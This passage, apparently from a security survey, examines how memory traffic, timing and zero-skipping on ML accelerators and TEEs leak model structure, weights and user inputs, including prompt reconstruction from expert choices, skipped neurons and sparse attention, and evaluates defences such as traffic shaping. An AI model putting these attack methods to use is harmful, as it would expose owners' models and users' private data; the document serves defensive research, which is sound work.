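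The closest evidence from newer commercial hardware comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which examined Nvidia's confidential computing mode. This mode encrypts data transferred between the host processor and the GPU. Transfers between the host's driver and a control processor on the GPU took much longer for 4,096 bytes than for small amounts. Between 8 and 256 bytes, size made little difference because most of the time was a fixed delay. An observer could therefore estimate the size of large transfers from their timing, which the paper calls a potential side channel. The paper did not try to recover a model this way.

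The timing attacks that *CloakLM* mentions also measure links between devices, such as PCIe, rather than the traffic between an accelerator and its own memory.

It is unclear whether the 2021 method would work on a large language model. Such models consist mostly of identical blocks in sequence, and Banerjee and colleagues found boundaries between identical layers the hardest to detect. But an attacker who noticed the repetition could count the blocks without identifying the layers inside them.

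The differences in bandwidth between layers may also be smaller when a language model writes an answer for a single user. The model then uses each weight only once per step, like the fully connected layer described earlier, so memory speed limits almost every layer and the connection is busy nearly all the time. A contrast like the one between AlexNet's second and third layers, which came from their different amounts of computation per weight, would mostly disappear. It might return while the model reads a long prompt, because the model then uses each weight many times.

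A counter would also need more frequent readings to show the same detail. The TPU in the first section loads 12.5 GB in about 10 milliseconds, or about 5 MB in the 4 microseconds between two readings. AlexNet's entire third layer would easily fit into one reading, but a large model has much bigger layers. If the 12.5 GB were divided equally among 100 layers, each would span 25 readings, enough to find a layer but perhaps not to count its tiles.

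The total memory traffic would be much easier to measure than the individual layers. If a hypervisor can tell where each step of text generation begins, it can add up the bytes transferred until the next step to estimate how much memory the weights take up. For a model that uses only some of its weights at each step, this gives the approximate size of the weights used. The method needs no library of known layers and no classifier, and a slow counter would be enough.

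## Can traffic and timing expose weights or users' inputs?

A model's structure is the same for every user, so an attacker who recovers it learns nothing about any particular input. Traffic and timing can reveal an input or the values of the weights only if those values affect how much data the accelerator moves or how long it takes, which they don't on a simple accelerator.

### When every input looks the same

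MGX relies on accelerators having a fixed memory access pattern and execution time. Hua and colleagues state that this holds as long as the accelerator doesn't use dynamic pruning, which means skipping unnecessary work during a run. The amount of data depends on a layer's dimensions, not on the values in it. A zero takes up as many bytes as any other number and takes just as long to multiply by. A chest X-ray with a tumour therefore causes the same requests, at the same times, as one without.

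*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes a secure accelerator that takes its instructions from an untrusted host processor. It is designed so that no instruction outputs secret data unencrypted or takes an amount of time that depends on secret values. The host can therefore issue any sequence of instructions without learning about the data. But the host must know the network's structure to schedule its layers, so GuardNN treats the structure as public and protects the inputs and weights.

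The argument follows from how the hardware works and is convincing for an ordinary image classifier. It also holds for static pruning, in which the owner removes unimportant weights before deployment, because the same weights are missing for every input.

### How skipping zeros breaks the rule

ReLU may turn a large share of a layer's outputs into zeros. Many accelerators save time or traffic by not storing, moving or multiplying these zeros. The number of zeros depends on the input, so the amount of remaining work does too.

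Suppose a layer produces eight results of one byte each. The chip compresses them by writing one byte that marks which results are non-zero, followed by only the non-zero values:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Results before ReLU | 5, −2, −7, 1, −4, −1, −3, 6 | 2, 4, −1, 3, 8, −5, 1, 7 |
| Results after ReLU | 5, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 2, 4, 0, 3, 8, 0, 1, 7 |
| Marker byte | 10010001 | 11011011 |
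| Bytes written without compression | 8 | 8 |
| Bytes written with compression | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 6 = 7 |

Counter-mode encryption doesn't change the length of the data, so an observer who sees four bytes cross the connection can subtract the marker byte and conclude that three results were non-zero and five were zero.

Real memory moves data in blocks, which makes the count only slightly less precise. AlexNet's third layer has 64,896 outputs, so its markers take up 8,112 bytes. If the observer counts 700 blocks of 64 bytes, between 36,625 and 36,688 of the outputs were non-zero.

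Hua and colleagues measured how much the traffic varies when they tested MGX with dynamic pruning. They counted how often ResNet-50 accessed its intermediate results for different images:

| Method | Fewest accesses per image | Most accesses per image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing non-zero values with their positions | 1,936,000 | 2,239,000 | 15.7% |
| Storing the lengths of runs of zeros | 1,322,000 | 1,426,000 | 7.9% |
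| Skipping whole grids that are over 90% zeros | 1,796,000 | 1,827,000 | 1.7% |

MGX still decrypts correctly when the chip skips accesses. The results that demonstrate this also show that total traffic for the same model can differ from one image to another.

### Recovering weights and filter sizes

An attacker who can choose the inputs can use these counts to measure the weights. In the attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), the attacker only needs to observe writes.

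For example, suppose the attacker sends an image that is black except for one pixel with value *x*, and one filter has a weight of −2 at that pixel and a bias of 6. The result is 6 − 2*x*. When the attacker raises *x* to 3, the result reaches zero and the chip stops writing it, so the count of non-zero results falls by one. This tells the attacker, without decrypting anything, that the weight is minus one third of the bias.

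In a layer without padding, such as AlexNet's first, each filter covers the corner pixel in only one position, so a pixel there isolates one weight per filter. The attacker still has to tell the filters' output grids apart, which is easy with readable addresses because each grid usually has its own region of memory. With encrypted addresses, the attacker would need some other sign of where one grid ends, such as a pause in the writes. Deeper layers are harder to measure because the attacker can't set their inputs directly.

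HuffDuff, a 2023 attack, uses similar inputs to find filter sizes, even in pruned networks. These networks had seemed safer from structure theft because the size of a compressed array no longer equals the product of its dimensions. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) explains that HuffDuff gets around this by using the fact that a pixel at the edge of an image influences fewer results than one in the middle, because a filter near the edge hangs partly over the side.

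They illustrate the effect with a row of 32 values, all zero except for a single 1. If the filter contains no zeros and ReLU removes nothing, the number of non-zero results is:

| Position of the 1 | Filter 3 wide | Filter 5 wide | Filter 7 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Fourth | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The attacker moves the 1 inwards from the edge and watches where the count stops rising. The zeros in pruned filters make the pattern less regular, but Shrivastava and Sarangi found that it still depended on the filter's width. In a small five-layer network, the effect was strongest in the first layer and faded in later ones.

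HuffDuff relies on the number of non-zero values that each layer writes. An attacker who knows the layer boundaries can infer this number from the traffic volume, so address encryption would not stop the attack. Padding a layer with extra zeros would not stop it either, because the compression removes them. To counter the attack, SparseLock packs compressed data into bins of equal size.

### Guessing the answer

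Measuring weights takes many queries, but the weights stay the same throughout. A user's input is a harder target because the attacker can observe only one run on it. *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a single run is enough to reveal how a classifier labelled a user's picture.

The attacker has a copy of the victim's model and can observe the addresses of all off-chip accesses, but can't decrypt the data. The attacker counts the non-zero values in every output grid of every convolution layer. The version of AlexNet used in the earlier sections has 1,376 such grids, so each picture gives a list of 1,376 counts. The attacker runs the copy on other pictures, records the counts and the resulting labels, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the counts.

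Wu and colleagues also tested a simple defence that divides each grid into groups of 8 or 16 values, so that the attacker learns only how many groups contain a non-zero value.

| Victim model | Possible labels | Correct first guesses | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1,000 | 24.4% | 19.7% (groups of 8) |
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 77.4% | 51.5% (groups of 8) |
| ResNet-20 | 100 | 64.1% | 40.6% (groups of 8) |
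| ResNet-18 | 100 | 40.0% | 31.5% (groups of 16) |

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time for AlexNet, so even 19.7% accuracy is a serious leak. In a separate test, the victim skipped whole grids, and an attacker who knew only which grids were skipped picked the correct label out of ten 61.6% of the time.

When the chip skips whole grids, the attacker needs addresses to tell which ones it skipped, because the volume of traffic would show only how many. For the finer method, volume could be enough if the attacker can separate the grids. An attacker who knew only each layer's total would have five counts for AlexNet instead of 1,376, and Wu and colleagues did not test how well those five would work. They simulated all their attacks and left open whether the method works on real hardware.

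### Timing without watching memory

Skipping zeros can also change how long a computation takes. Two recent attacks measure this through a service's response time, without observing the memory connection.

*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) studied Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplication unit inside Intel's server processors. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 clock cycles on average when the operands contained no zeros, 45,953 when half were zeros and 38,747 when all were.

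One timing attack reveals which of a model's weights are zero. The attacker sends many pairs of inputs and times the answers. Each pair consists of a random input of 64 numbers and a second input with the zeros and non-zeros swapped. A non-zero weight slows the computation only if the matching input number is also non-zero, so the input with more non-zeros matched to non-zero weights tends to take longer. Over many pairs, the attacker can tell which weights are non-zero.

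THOR, an attack on Intel's AMX by Dizani and colleagues, reveals only whether a weight is zero. Against a single-layer network with 64 weights, it classified 60% of them correctly after five minutes, not much better than chance, and all of them after 50 minutes. At that rate, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would take about 25 years. THOR is good evidence that AMX leaks information about weights, but it is far from a practical way to copy a large model.

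*FEATUREBLEED* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) targets personal data instead. Many services add private information to a request before running the model. A hospital system, for example, might receive only a patient's number and look up the diagnosis itself. The attacker, an ordinary user of the service, submits someone's identifier and tries to infer the hidden information from the response time.

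Asher and colleagues were most accurate at identifying surgical procedures in Texas hospital records. With ten possible procedures, they identified the right one in about 61% of cases on Intel processors, with or without AMX, and in 70.3% on an Nvidia A100 GPU. They were right 45.2% of the time for marital status, which had five possible values, and 25.1% of the time for the organ shown in a medical image, which had eleven.

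The attacker's classifier behind these figures used the service's answer and the facts about the person that weren't secret, as well as timing. Those other inputs can also help reveal the secret; for example, someone's age is a strong clue to their marital status. Asher and colleagues compare their results with random guessing rather than with the same classifier without timing, so we can't tell how much timing adds.

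The timing differences were also small, typically 20,000 to 30,000 cycles, or about 10 microseconds at 3 GHz. Ordinary network delays vary by more than that, so an attacker on the internet would probably need to repeat each query many times.

The cause isn't settled either. Both papers attribute the differences to hardware that skips zeros. But Dizani and colleagues could measure the differences well only after AMX had been idle for a while, and a unit that skipped zeros should be faster when busy too. Asher and colleagues point out that multiplying zeros used 12 nanojoules per operation, compared with 15 for ones. That fits zero skipping, but a circuit that performs every multiplication would also use less energy on zeros, because fewer of its bits change.

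Intel and Nvidia confirmed the FeatureBleed findings, said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks and recommended software defences. Asher and colleagues suggest delaying every response until the longest possible running time has passed, which made responses 7.24% slower on average.

### What changes with the text in a language model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. MGX's argument still applies to how an ordinary model reads its weights at each step, although longer answers take more steps.

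Traffic also grows with the length of the context, because the model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and reads them back at every later step. If these results take up 128 KB per token, each step after a 1,000-token prompt reads 128 MB from the cache in addition to the weights. With 12.5 GB of weights, as in the first section's example, that is only about 1% more traffic. But the weights add the same amount at every step, so an attacker with an accurate counter can subtract it and divide the rest by 128 KB to get the context length. A busy server often handles several users in one step, and the attacker would then see only their combined total.

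The length of a prompt may be visible anyway. In *OTRO*'s threat model, the attacker can directly observe the prompt's length in bytes, which almost exactly determines the number of tokenizer lookups.

Newer models and serving systems save work by reading only part of the weights or part of the cache. This makes the traffic depend on what the text says as well as on how long it is:

| Method | What the text determines | What volume reveals | What addresses add |
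|---|---|---|---|
| Expert selection | Which groups of weights the model reads | Nothing for one token, some overlap for several | The chosen experts |
| Skipping inactive neurons | Which neurons' weights the model reads | How many neurons were active | Which neurons were active |
| Sparse attention with a fixed share | Which cached tokens the model reads | The length of the context | The position of those tokens |

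The middle column assumes that all experts are the same size and that the model uses the same number for every token. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 8 for each token, one token always loads 8. Two tokens processed together load between 8 and 16, depending on how many they share.

### Reading text from expert choices

A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into separate networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much of the text they could reconstruct from the expert selections alone. They trained a model on 100 million tokens of text paired with the selections. On new 32-token passages, its top prediction was correct for 91.2% of tokens. A simpler network that didn't use the whole sequence reached 63.1%.

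Nuriyev and Kulp assume that the attacker knows every choice of expert. They describe ways to obtain this information but concentrate on what it reveals. *MoEcho* (2025) uses four side channels in CPUs and GPUs to observe when and where experts run, and it recovers both users' inputs and the model's responses.

On an exposed memory connection, the choices would show up as reads from different address ranges. Encrypting the addresses would help a lot, because the traffic volume for a single token would always be the same.

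### Reading text from skipped neurons

In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked a language model running on a CPU inside Intel TDX. The serving software, PowerInfer, skips the weights of neurons whose output is zero. In most of the models they tested, one neuron's weights in the relevant layer take up 8 KB, or two memory pages. An attacker who can see which pages the program accesses can therefore tell which neurons were active.

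An attacker who controls the host software can block access to selected memory pages. When the protected program tries to read one, the processor sends the host a notification that identifies the page. The attack therefore needs no probe, and encrypting the addresses on the memory connection wouldn't prevent it.

Watching every neuron would slow the victim down noticeably, so Jo and colleagues chose up to 100 neurons in the first layer whose activity best distinguishes tokens. In principle, 15 yes-or-no signals can distinguish 32,768 tokens, slightly more than the vocabulary of the smaller models. To reconstruct the text, the attacker runs a copy of the model on the tokens recovered so far and tries possible next tokens, starting with the most likely. The attacker guesses the first one that would activate the same neurons.

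With 100 neurons, the attack recovered prompts and responses almost perfectly for all five models and slowed the victim by only 3.7% to 7.2%. With fewer neurons, the reconstructions had small errors. One reconstruction with 40 neurons had "2001" instead of "1984" in the prompt but was otherwise correct.

The attack needs a copy of the weights, or at least of the public model that the victim started from. It still worked when the owner had fine-tuned the model privately, although for one model it then needed 400 neurons to recover most of the text correctly. The attack also needs the victim to run software that skips neurons. Llama 2 and Gemma normally have few exact zeros, so Jo and colleagues modified them to drop the weakest half of the activity in each layer. The results for those two therefore don't apply to the models as people usually run them.

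Moving part of the work to a GPU only sometimes helps prevent reconstruction. When the attacker could see only the less active half of the neurons, reconstruction failed almost completely for OPT-6.7b but remained perfect for three other models with just 50 neurons.

Jo and colleagues note that a probe on the memory connection could also reveal which neurons are active, but they did not test one. If the addresses were encrypted, the probe would show only how many neurons were active. That is much less information, but Wu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers shows that enough counts can still reveal a lot.

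### Reading text from sparse attention

Attention is the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens. With a long context this takes a lot of computation, so some systems use sparse attention, which reads only the cached tokens that seem most relevant. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model selects the top 10% of a prompt of about 2,000 tokens for each new token. Replacing "obesity" with "asthma" in an otherwise identical query changed the selection.

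In the attack Chen and colleagues describe, the attacker runs an ordinary program on the same GPU as the victim. The program detects which parts of the cached context the victim reads by measuring the effects on the GPU's shared cache and on the shared unit that stores recent address translations. These measurements are coarse because one memory page can hold the cached data of many tokens. Chen and colleagues put that data at 10 to 30 KB per token and layer, and a GPU memory page at 64 KB to 2 MB, so a page can hold anywhere from two to about 200 tokens. The attacker uses a trained model to fill in the missing detail.

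The attack inferred attributes of the query with 90.9% success and reconstructed responses with 87.3% success, averaged over three language models, three kinds of sparse attention and three sets of private data. The setting favoured the attacker. The victim began every request with the same public instructions, which gave the attacker a fixed text to compare against, and the provider hadn't divided the GPU into separate partitions. Adding randomness to the sparse attention made the attack less accurate but also made the model's answers worse.

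The measurements come from inside the GPU, so they don't show what a probe or a bandwidth counter would reveal. If the model always reads 10% of the context, the volume of traffic reveals only the context's length. A system that read every token above some relevance score would reveal more, because the number of tokens read would depend on the text.

In May 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets* reported that nobody had systematically studied attention patterns or cache accesses as side channels in TEEs. It listed speculative decoding as another gap. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them, so the amount of work depends on how predictable the text is. Two attacks only partly fill these gaps. The one by Jo and colleagues runs against a TEE but doesn't target attention, and the one by Chen and colleagues targets attention, but on a GPU shared by ordinary programs.

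### Keeping the savings but hiding the choices

An owner can restore fixed traffic by turning these optimisations off, but doing so gives up large savings in computation. Jo and colleagues cite speedups of up to two times from skipping neurons. *TENNOR*, a system for training networks on a processor inside Intel TDX, is meant to keep most of the savings while hiding which neurons the program uses. It is designed for models whose last layer has hundreds of thousands of neurons, such as product recommenders.

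For each training example, TENNOR updates only the neurons that are likely to matter, which it finds in a table that groups similar neurons into buckets. If it read only the buckets it needed, the memory addresses would reveal which ones they were. TENNOR therefore collects the requests from a whole batch of examples and reads every bucket in a fixed order. At each bucket, it checks for matching requests using instructions that make the same memory accesses whether or not there is a match. It also pads every bucket to the same size with dummy neurons.

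One scan of the whole table serves the entire batch. TENNOR processed batches 13 to 470 times faster than a version that used Path ORAM, and it cut one training run from 208 hours to about 26 minutes.

The host still learns the layer sizes, the size of each batch and the number of training steps. More importantly, it can see which positions in each input are non-zero, though not their values. In a recommender with one position per product, those positions could reveal everything a customer has bought. TENNOR could hide this by processing every position, zero or not, which would add at most 0.07% to the time per batch. The published timings exclude this step, but it would add so little time that there is little reason to omit it in practice.

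TENNOR also excludes timing attacks. On hardware like AMX, where multiplications can finish sooner when the operands are zero, two batches with the same sequence of accesses could take different amounts of time.

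## Can traffic be made uniform, and what still leaks?

A bandwidth trace reveals a model's layers because traffic rises and falls with the computation. Traffic shaping removes that connection by sending requests on a schedule that doesn't depend on the computation. Banerjee and colleagues tested this defence on the same small accelerator they had attacked. It hid the layer boundaries well and slowed the networks by 14.6% on average. But the total running time stayed visible, and that may be enough to identify a model.

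InvisiMem, proposed by Aga and Narayanasamy, follows the same principle by sending packets at a constant rate. It needs memory with its own logic layer, whereas a shaper inside the accelerator works with ordinary memory.

### How a constant-rate shaper works

The compiler first divides each layer's inputs and weights into bursts of one size and pads any burst that the data don't fill. In *SESAME*, Banerjee and colleagues describe the hardware that takes over when the model runs:

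1. The engine that moves data splits every load into requests of equal size and puts them in a queue.
2. A timer runs out at fixed intervals. Each time, the shaper sends the next request in the queue.
3. If the queue is empty, the shaper sends a dummy request.
4. If the queue is full, the accelerator has to wait before it can ask for more data.

Suppose a layer asks for three bursts at once and a fourth one a little later:

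| Interval | New requests | Shaper sends | Left in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Real request | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | Real request | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | Real request | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | Dummy request | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | Real request | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | Dummy request | 0 |

Someone watching the connection sees six equal requests at equal intervals. Without the shaper, the first three would have crossed in a single burst, whose size would have revealed the size of a tile. The scheme also depends on address encryption, because an observer who could read the addresses might identify the dummy requests.

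Writes need a separate queue and timer, since a sudden burst of writes would reveal the end of a layer. Dummy writes must not corrupt real data. Banerjee and colleagues suggest an encrypted flag that marks each write as real or dummy, but ordinary memory can't read such a flag, so dummy writes also need addresses that hold no real data.

The shaper has to sit between the accelerator and every counter an attacker can read, because a counter on the accelerator's side would still record the real traffic.

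### What the schedule costs

The owner has to choose a rate high enough that layers needing a lot of data don't have to wait, but a higher rate makes the chip send more dummy requests. At 200 MB/s, the rate in the 2021 test, AlexNet's second layer would need about 35 MB/s for its weights, so the shaper would send nearly five dummy requests for each real one. The third layer needs about 151 MB/s, so only a quarter of the requests would be dummies. By comparison, the encryption and integrity checks that Xuan and colleagues designed for SeDA increased traffic by 0.12% on a server chip.

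The slowdown is much smaller than the extra traffic because most of the dummy traffic is sent when the connection would otherwise be idle. Banerjee and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 14.6% across their six networks, with a worst case of 19.3%. They limited the slowdown by choosing new tile sizes to suit the fixed rate, which is possible because the compiler knows a network's demands in advance.

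These figures probably don't cover the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet and the VGG networks. AlexNet's three fully connected layers hold about 58.6 million weights, and their speed is limited by how fast those weights load. If the unprotected accelerator had the 400 MB/s that *SESAME* lists for the same board, these layers would take about 0.15 seconds without shaping and 0.29 seconds with traffic shaped to 200 MB/s. The convolution layers add about 0.04 seconds, so the complete network would take roughly 75% longer with shaping. A higher shaped rate would avoid most of this delay, but the convolution layers would then need more dummies.

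The slowdowns in *SESAME* cover the whole system. They include encryption and the erasure of secrets from the chip's internal memory, as well as shaping when the model is private:

| How customers share the accelerator | Rate per customer | With the QARMA-128 cipher | With AES-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 400 MB/s | 3.8% to 25.8% | 4.9% to 34.9% |
| Four at once | 100 MB/s | 3.3% to 12.8% | 4.9% to 16.7% |

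The low ends presumably come from settings where only the input is secret, because Banerjee and colleagues turn on the shaper only when the model is private. The relative overhead is lower with four customers because each has so little bandwidth that memory already limits the unprotected version.

A language model generating text for one user would also need few dummies on a schedule close to full speed, because its memory connection is busy nearly all the time. It would need many more while the model reads a long prompt or the chip waits for the next request.

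The shaper itself is small. It took up 2.6% of the programmable chip's logic and 3.2% of its memory blocks.

A software-only alternative is to use one tile size for every layer, so that all the bursts look alike. To estimate the slowdown, Banerjee and colleagues ran each network with 800 tile configurations. The median configuration took about 1.2 times as long as the fastest, and some took 1.6 to 2 times as long. These figures measure the slowdown from a poor choice of tiles rather than from a single tile size, because their paper, *SESAME*, describes the configurations as combinations across layers, which need not use one size throughout.

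The team also did not test whether equal tiles would stop the attack. Bursts of equal size can still arrive at unequal intervals, because layers differ in how many times they use each weight. The chip uses each weight 729 times in AlexNet's second layer and 169 times in its third. If each weight crosses the connection once, a tile of the same size would keep the chip busy more than four times as long in the second layer as in the third.

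### How well the shaper hid the layers

After shaping, Banerjee and colleagues ran their boundary detector again, still set to find every real boundary. Its precision fell sharply, which leaves the attacker with many more candidates to sort through:

| Network | Real boundaries | Precision before | Precision after | Candidates after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 | 1 | 0.03 | About 133 |
| VGG-11 | 6 | 1 | 0.01 | About 600 |
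| VGG-16 | 11 | 1 | 0.00011 | About 100,000 |

On the three ResNets, the detector failed to find every boundary even with more than 10,000 false ones for each real one.

The paper gives the overall precision as less than 0.01%, which fits the ResNets but not AlexNet or VGG-11. For AlexNet, there are about 12 million ways to choose four boundaries from 133. An attacker couldn't train a network for each choice, but could list them all by computer in seconds and discard those whose layers don't fit together. AlexNet is therefore much less safe than the ResNets.

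*SESAME* (Banerjee et al.) derives the candidates differently for a shaped trace. The attacker measures the running time of every possible layer beforehand, then lists the times when some combination of layers could have ended. A short network has few such combinations, which may be why AlexNet did worst.

Shaping also doesn't stop an attacker from identifying a layer once its start and end are known. Given those boundaries, the classifiers did about as well on shaped traffic as an attacker who used only running times, which had been enough to identify every layer of AlexNet and VGG-11. The defence therefore depends on hiding the boundaries everywhere an attacker can observe them, including outside the memory connection. On a GPU, the messages between the host processor and the GPU show when each kernel starts and ends, and a memory shaper doesn't hide those messages.

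All these tests used a counter. Banerjee and colleagues did not try the shaper against another customer who times delays in shared memory.

### The total running time

Like ORAM, a constant rate still reveals the total running time. If the shaper starts and stops with the program, an observer can multiply the rate by the running time to get the total traffic.

At 200 MB/s and one byte per weight, the chip needs at least this long to load each network's weights once:

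| Network | Weights | Time to load them | Rounded up to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 MB | 0.69 s | 0.8 s |
| VGG-11 | 133 MB | 0.66 s | 0.8 s |
| AlexNet | 62 MB | 0.31 s | 0.4 s |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 MB | 0.13 s | 0.2 s |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 MB | 0.11 s | 0.2 s |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 MB | 0.06 s | 0.1 s |

Real runs take longer because the chip also moves other data and sometimes has to wait for calculations to finish. But even the two closest networks, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, differ by nearly 0.02 seconds, or about 4,750 readings of the counter in the 2021 attack. Someone with a list of known models and their running times could probably tell all six apart without finding any layer boundaries.

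*SESAME* treats this as a separate leak. The owner can run the accelerator for a fixed time, or a scheduler can allocate time in slices whose size the owner chooses. The published figures don't include a separate slowdown for either option.

*Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel*, by Fletcher, Ren and colleagues, gives a limit on such leaks. An observer who sees one of *k* possible patterns learns at most log₂ *k* bits. A schedule that never varies has only one pattern, so it leaks log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If every run lasts one of *k* permitted times, the running time reveals at most log₂ *k* bits.

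The last column of the table shows what happens when only four times are permitted, treating the loading times as complete runs. The limit on leakage is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. VGG-11 now looks like VGG-16, and ResNet-34 looks like ResNet-50, but an attacker who knows that the model is one of these six can still recognise AlexNet and ResNet-18. A limit in bits is a poor measure of safety when the attacker has only a few possibilities to choose between.

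With a single permitted time of 0.8 seconds, the running time would reveal nothing, but ResNet-18 would take almost 14 times as long. If the permitted times double at each step, any run longer than the shortest permitted time is slowed by at most a factor of two. Eleven such times cover everything from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds, and the running time can then reveal at most about 3.5 bits.

A language model's running time also depends on the length of its answer. If the server pads every answer to a power of two from 1 to 4,096 tokens, there are 13 possible lengths, so the padded length can leak at most 3.7 bits. A short refusal would still stand out from a long answer, because revealing whether the model refused takes only one bit.

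These limits apply to a single run. Fletcher and colleagues warn that an attacker who can repeat a run *N* times may learn up to *N* times as much, and that making the program deterministic doesn't prevent this because other users' traffic changes the speed of the memory. If running times are padded, another customer could exploit this by slowing the memory a little more on each run. The amount of slowing needed to push the victim model's padded time from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds would show how close its actual running time had been to 0.2.

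A constant memory access rate suits general-purpose processors badly. In tests by Fletcher and colleagues, one program accessed memory 80 times as often with one input as with another. Their scheme for processors that use ORAM therefore lets the processor change its rate, but only at set times and only to one of four rates. If a run is divided into 16 periods, there are 4¹⁶ possible sequences of rates, so the rate changes reveal at most 32 bits. The scheme was 20% slower than ORAM without timing protection. At equal power, a single fixed rate was 30% slower than the variable one.

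Variable rates help neural networks less. In that scheme, the rate first changes after about a billion clock cycles, or roughly a second, and an image classifier would usually have finished by then. Changing the rate sooner, at every layer, would reveal the layer boundaries again.

An owner who wants to protect only users' inputs may not need a shaper. *TENNOR* uses data-oblivious programming to make memory accesses independent of secret inputs. This technique needs no new hardware, but it leaves the model's structure visible.

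### Matching the average but not the order

Most earlier work on traffic shaping concerns processors that several programs share. *Camouflage* (2017) describes hardware that controls the time between memory requests, and can do the same for the memory's responses. The intervals follow a distribution chosen in advance, with fake traffic added where needed. This is less wasteful than using a single fixed interval, and the design ran up to 50% faster than earlier defences.

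The weakness is that a distribution doesn't fix the order of the intervals. *DAGguise* (Deutsch, Yang and colleagues) gives the example of a distribution with one interval of 200 clock cycles and one of 400. The shaper can use either one first, depending on what the program does, and an attacker can tell the difference. Ten short and ten long intervals can be arranged in 184,756 orders, so by the same log₂ rule the order could reveal up to 17.5 bits. Camouflage also doesn't control which bank of memory cells each request goes to, and another program can detect the bank from its own delays.

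Deutsch and colleagues say Camouflage was designed to defend only against attackers with coarse timers. Coarse timing would be a poor assumption for a hypervisor, which can read its counters often, or for a probe on the wires.

DAGguise, from 2022, also fixes the order and the banks. Suppose a program waits 100 cycles after each request finishes before sending the next if a secret bit is 0, and 200 cycles if the bit is 1. The shaper always sends a request after 150 cycles. It delays each real request by 50 cycles when the bit is 0, and sometimes has to send a fake request when the bit is 1.

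Because the 150 cycles start when the previous request finishes, the schedule slows down if other programs are using the memory. In one example, the time from one request to the next grows from 250 to 325 cycles. The slowdown gives the other programs more bandwidth and reveals nothing about the secret, since the delay comes from their own traffic. Deutsch and colleagues checked the design's security with a formal verification tool. In simulations, the design slowed a two-core system by 10%.

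DAGguise is a good model for protecting customers from each other, though its designers tested it on ordinary programs rather than neural networks. They exclude attackers who probe the wires, and they don't try to hide the time at which a program ends. They argue that hardware can't hide this effectively and that programs have to handle it.

### Replacing dummies with useful requests

Dummy requests waste time and energy on unneeded data. In *Obsidian*, Banerjee and colleagues keep the constant-rate shaper from *SESAME* but try to fill its gaps with data that the accelerator will need soon.

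Loading the next layer's weights early works well when a layer that mostly computes comes before one that mostly loads data. The compiler finds parts of the chip's internal memory that the current layer no longer needs and loads the weights there. Weights never change, so the chip can fetch them at any time, but it can't fetch the next layer's input until the current layer has produced it. Each early load replaces a dummy load, so the traffic outside the chip looks the same.

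Obsidian also searches for better tile sizes, a better amount of data for each integrity tag and a better rate for the shaper. In simulations of seven networks, including a basic transformer, the improvements were:

| Reduction in running time | Server chip | Small device |
|---|---|---|
| From the search | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| From reordering loads | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Total as published | 29.6% | 20.6% |

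The totals are simple sums. If the second improvement is relative to the result of the first, the correct totals are 27.7% and 19.6%. More importantly, the baseline is a protected accelerator with poorly chosen tiles. An unprotected accelerator would also run faster with better tiles, so these percentages don't measure how much of the traffic-shaping overhead Obsidian removes.

The search may also create a small new leak. It tests several rates and picks the one that best balances speed and energy for the whole model. An observer can measure that rate, and an attacker with the same compiler can work out the rate for any public model. With 16 possible rates and four permitted running times, a run could reveal up to 6 bits, instead of 2 from the running time alone. A cloud provider could avoid this by using the same rate for every model, but this would lose some speed.

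### Why random noise wears off

Many defences add random dummy traffic instead of following a fixed schedule. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi write the traffic an attacker measures as *Y* = *X* + *N*, where *X* is the true traffic and *N* is the noise. They argue that three methods together can remove the noise.

The simplest way to remove the noise is to average many runs, because a layer's true size stays the same while the noise changes. If the noise typically varies by 5,000 bytes, the average of 10,000 runs is off by only about 50 bytes. Some dummy writes can be removed without averaging. One defence mixed 784 dummy writes with 1,568 real ones, but the next layer never read the dummies back, so anyone who could read the addresses could discard them.

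An attacker who averages the measurements still has the mean of the noise in the result. In the paper's example, a defence adds an average of 22,400 to the first layer of VGG-16, whose true size is 150,528, so the attacker's estimate is about 172,928. If the chip's designers built the 22,400 into the hardware, an insider could leak it. Shrivastava and Sarangi appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

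An attacker who knows similar networks can remove the remaining uncertainty about layer sizes. Most sizes are a square number multiplied by a smaller number, because images are usually square. An attacker whose estimate was off by 50 could notice that 150,528 is 224 × 224 × 3, the size of a standard colour image.

Shrivastava and Sarangi say they broke six published defences this way, using at most 60,000 runs for each. They estimate this would take 8 to 10 hours on real hardware.

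Their attack on DNNCloak, Che and Wang's scheme, is less convincing. It identifies dummy writes by looking for writes that leave the stored value unchanged, and they say this works even if the data and addresses are encrypted. It does work with deterministic encryption, but not with counter mode, which produces a different ciphertext on every write even when the value is the same.

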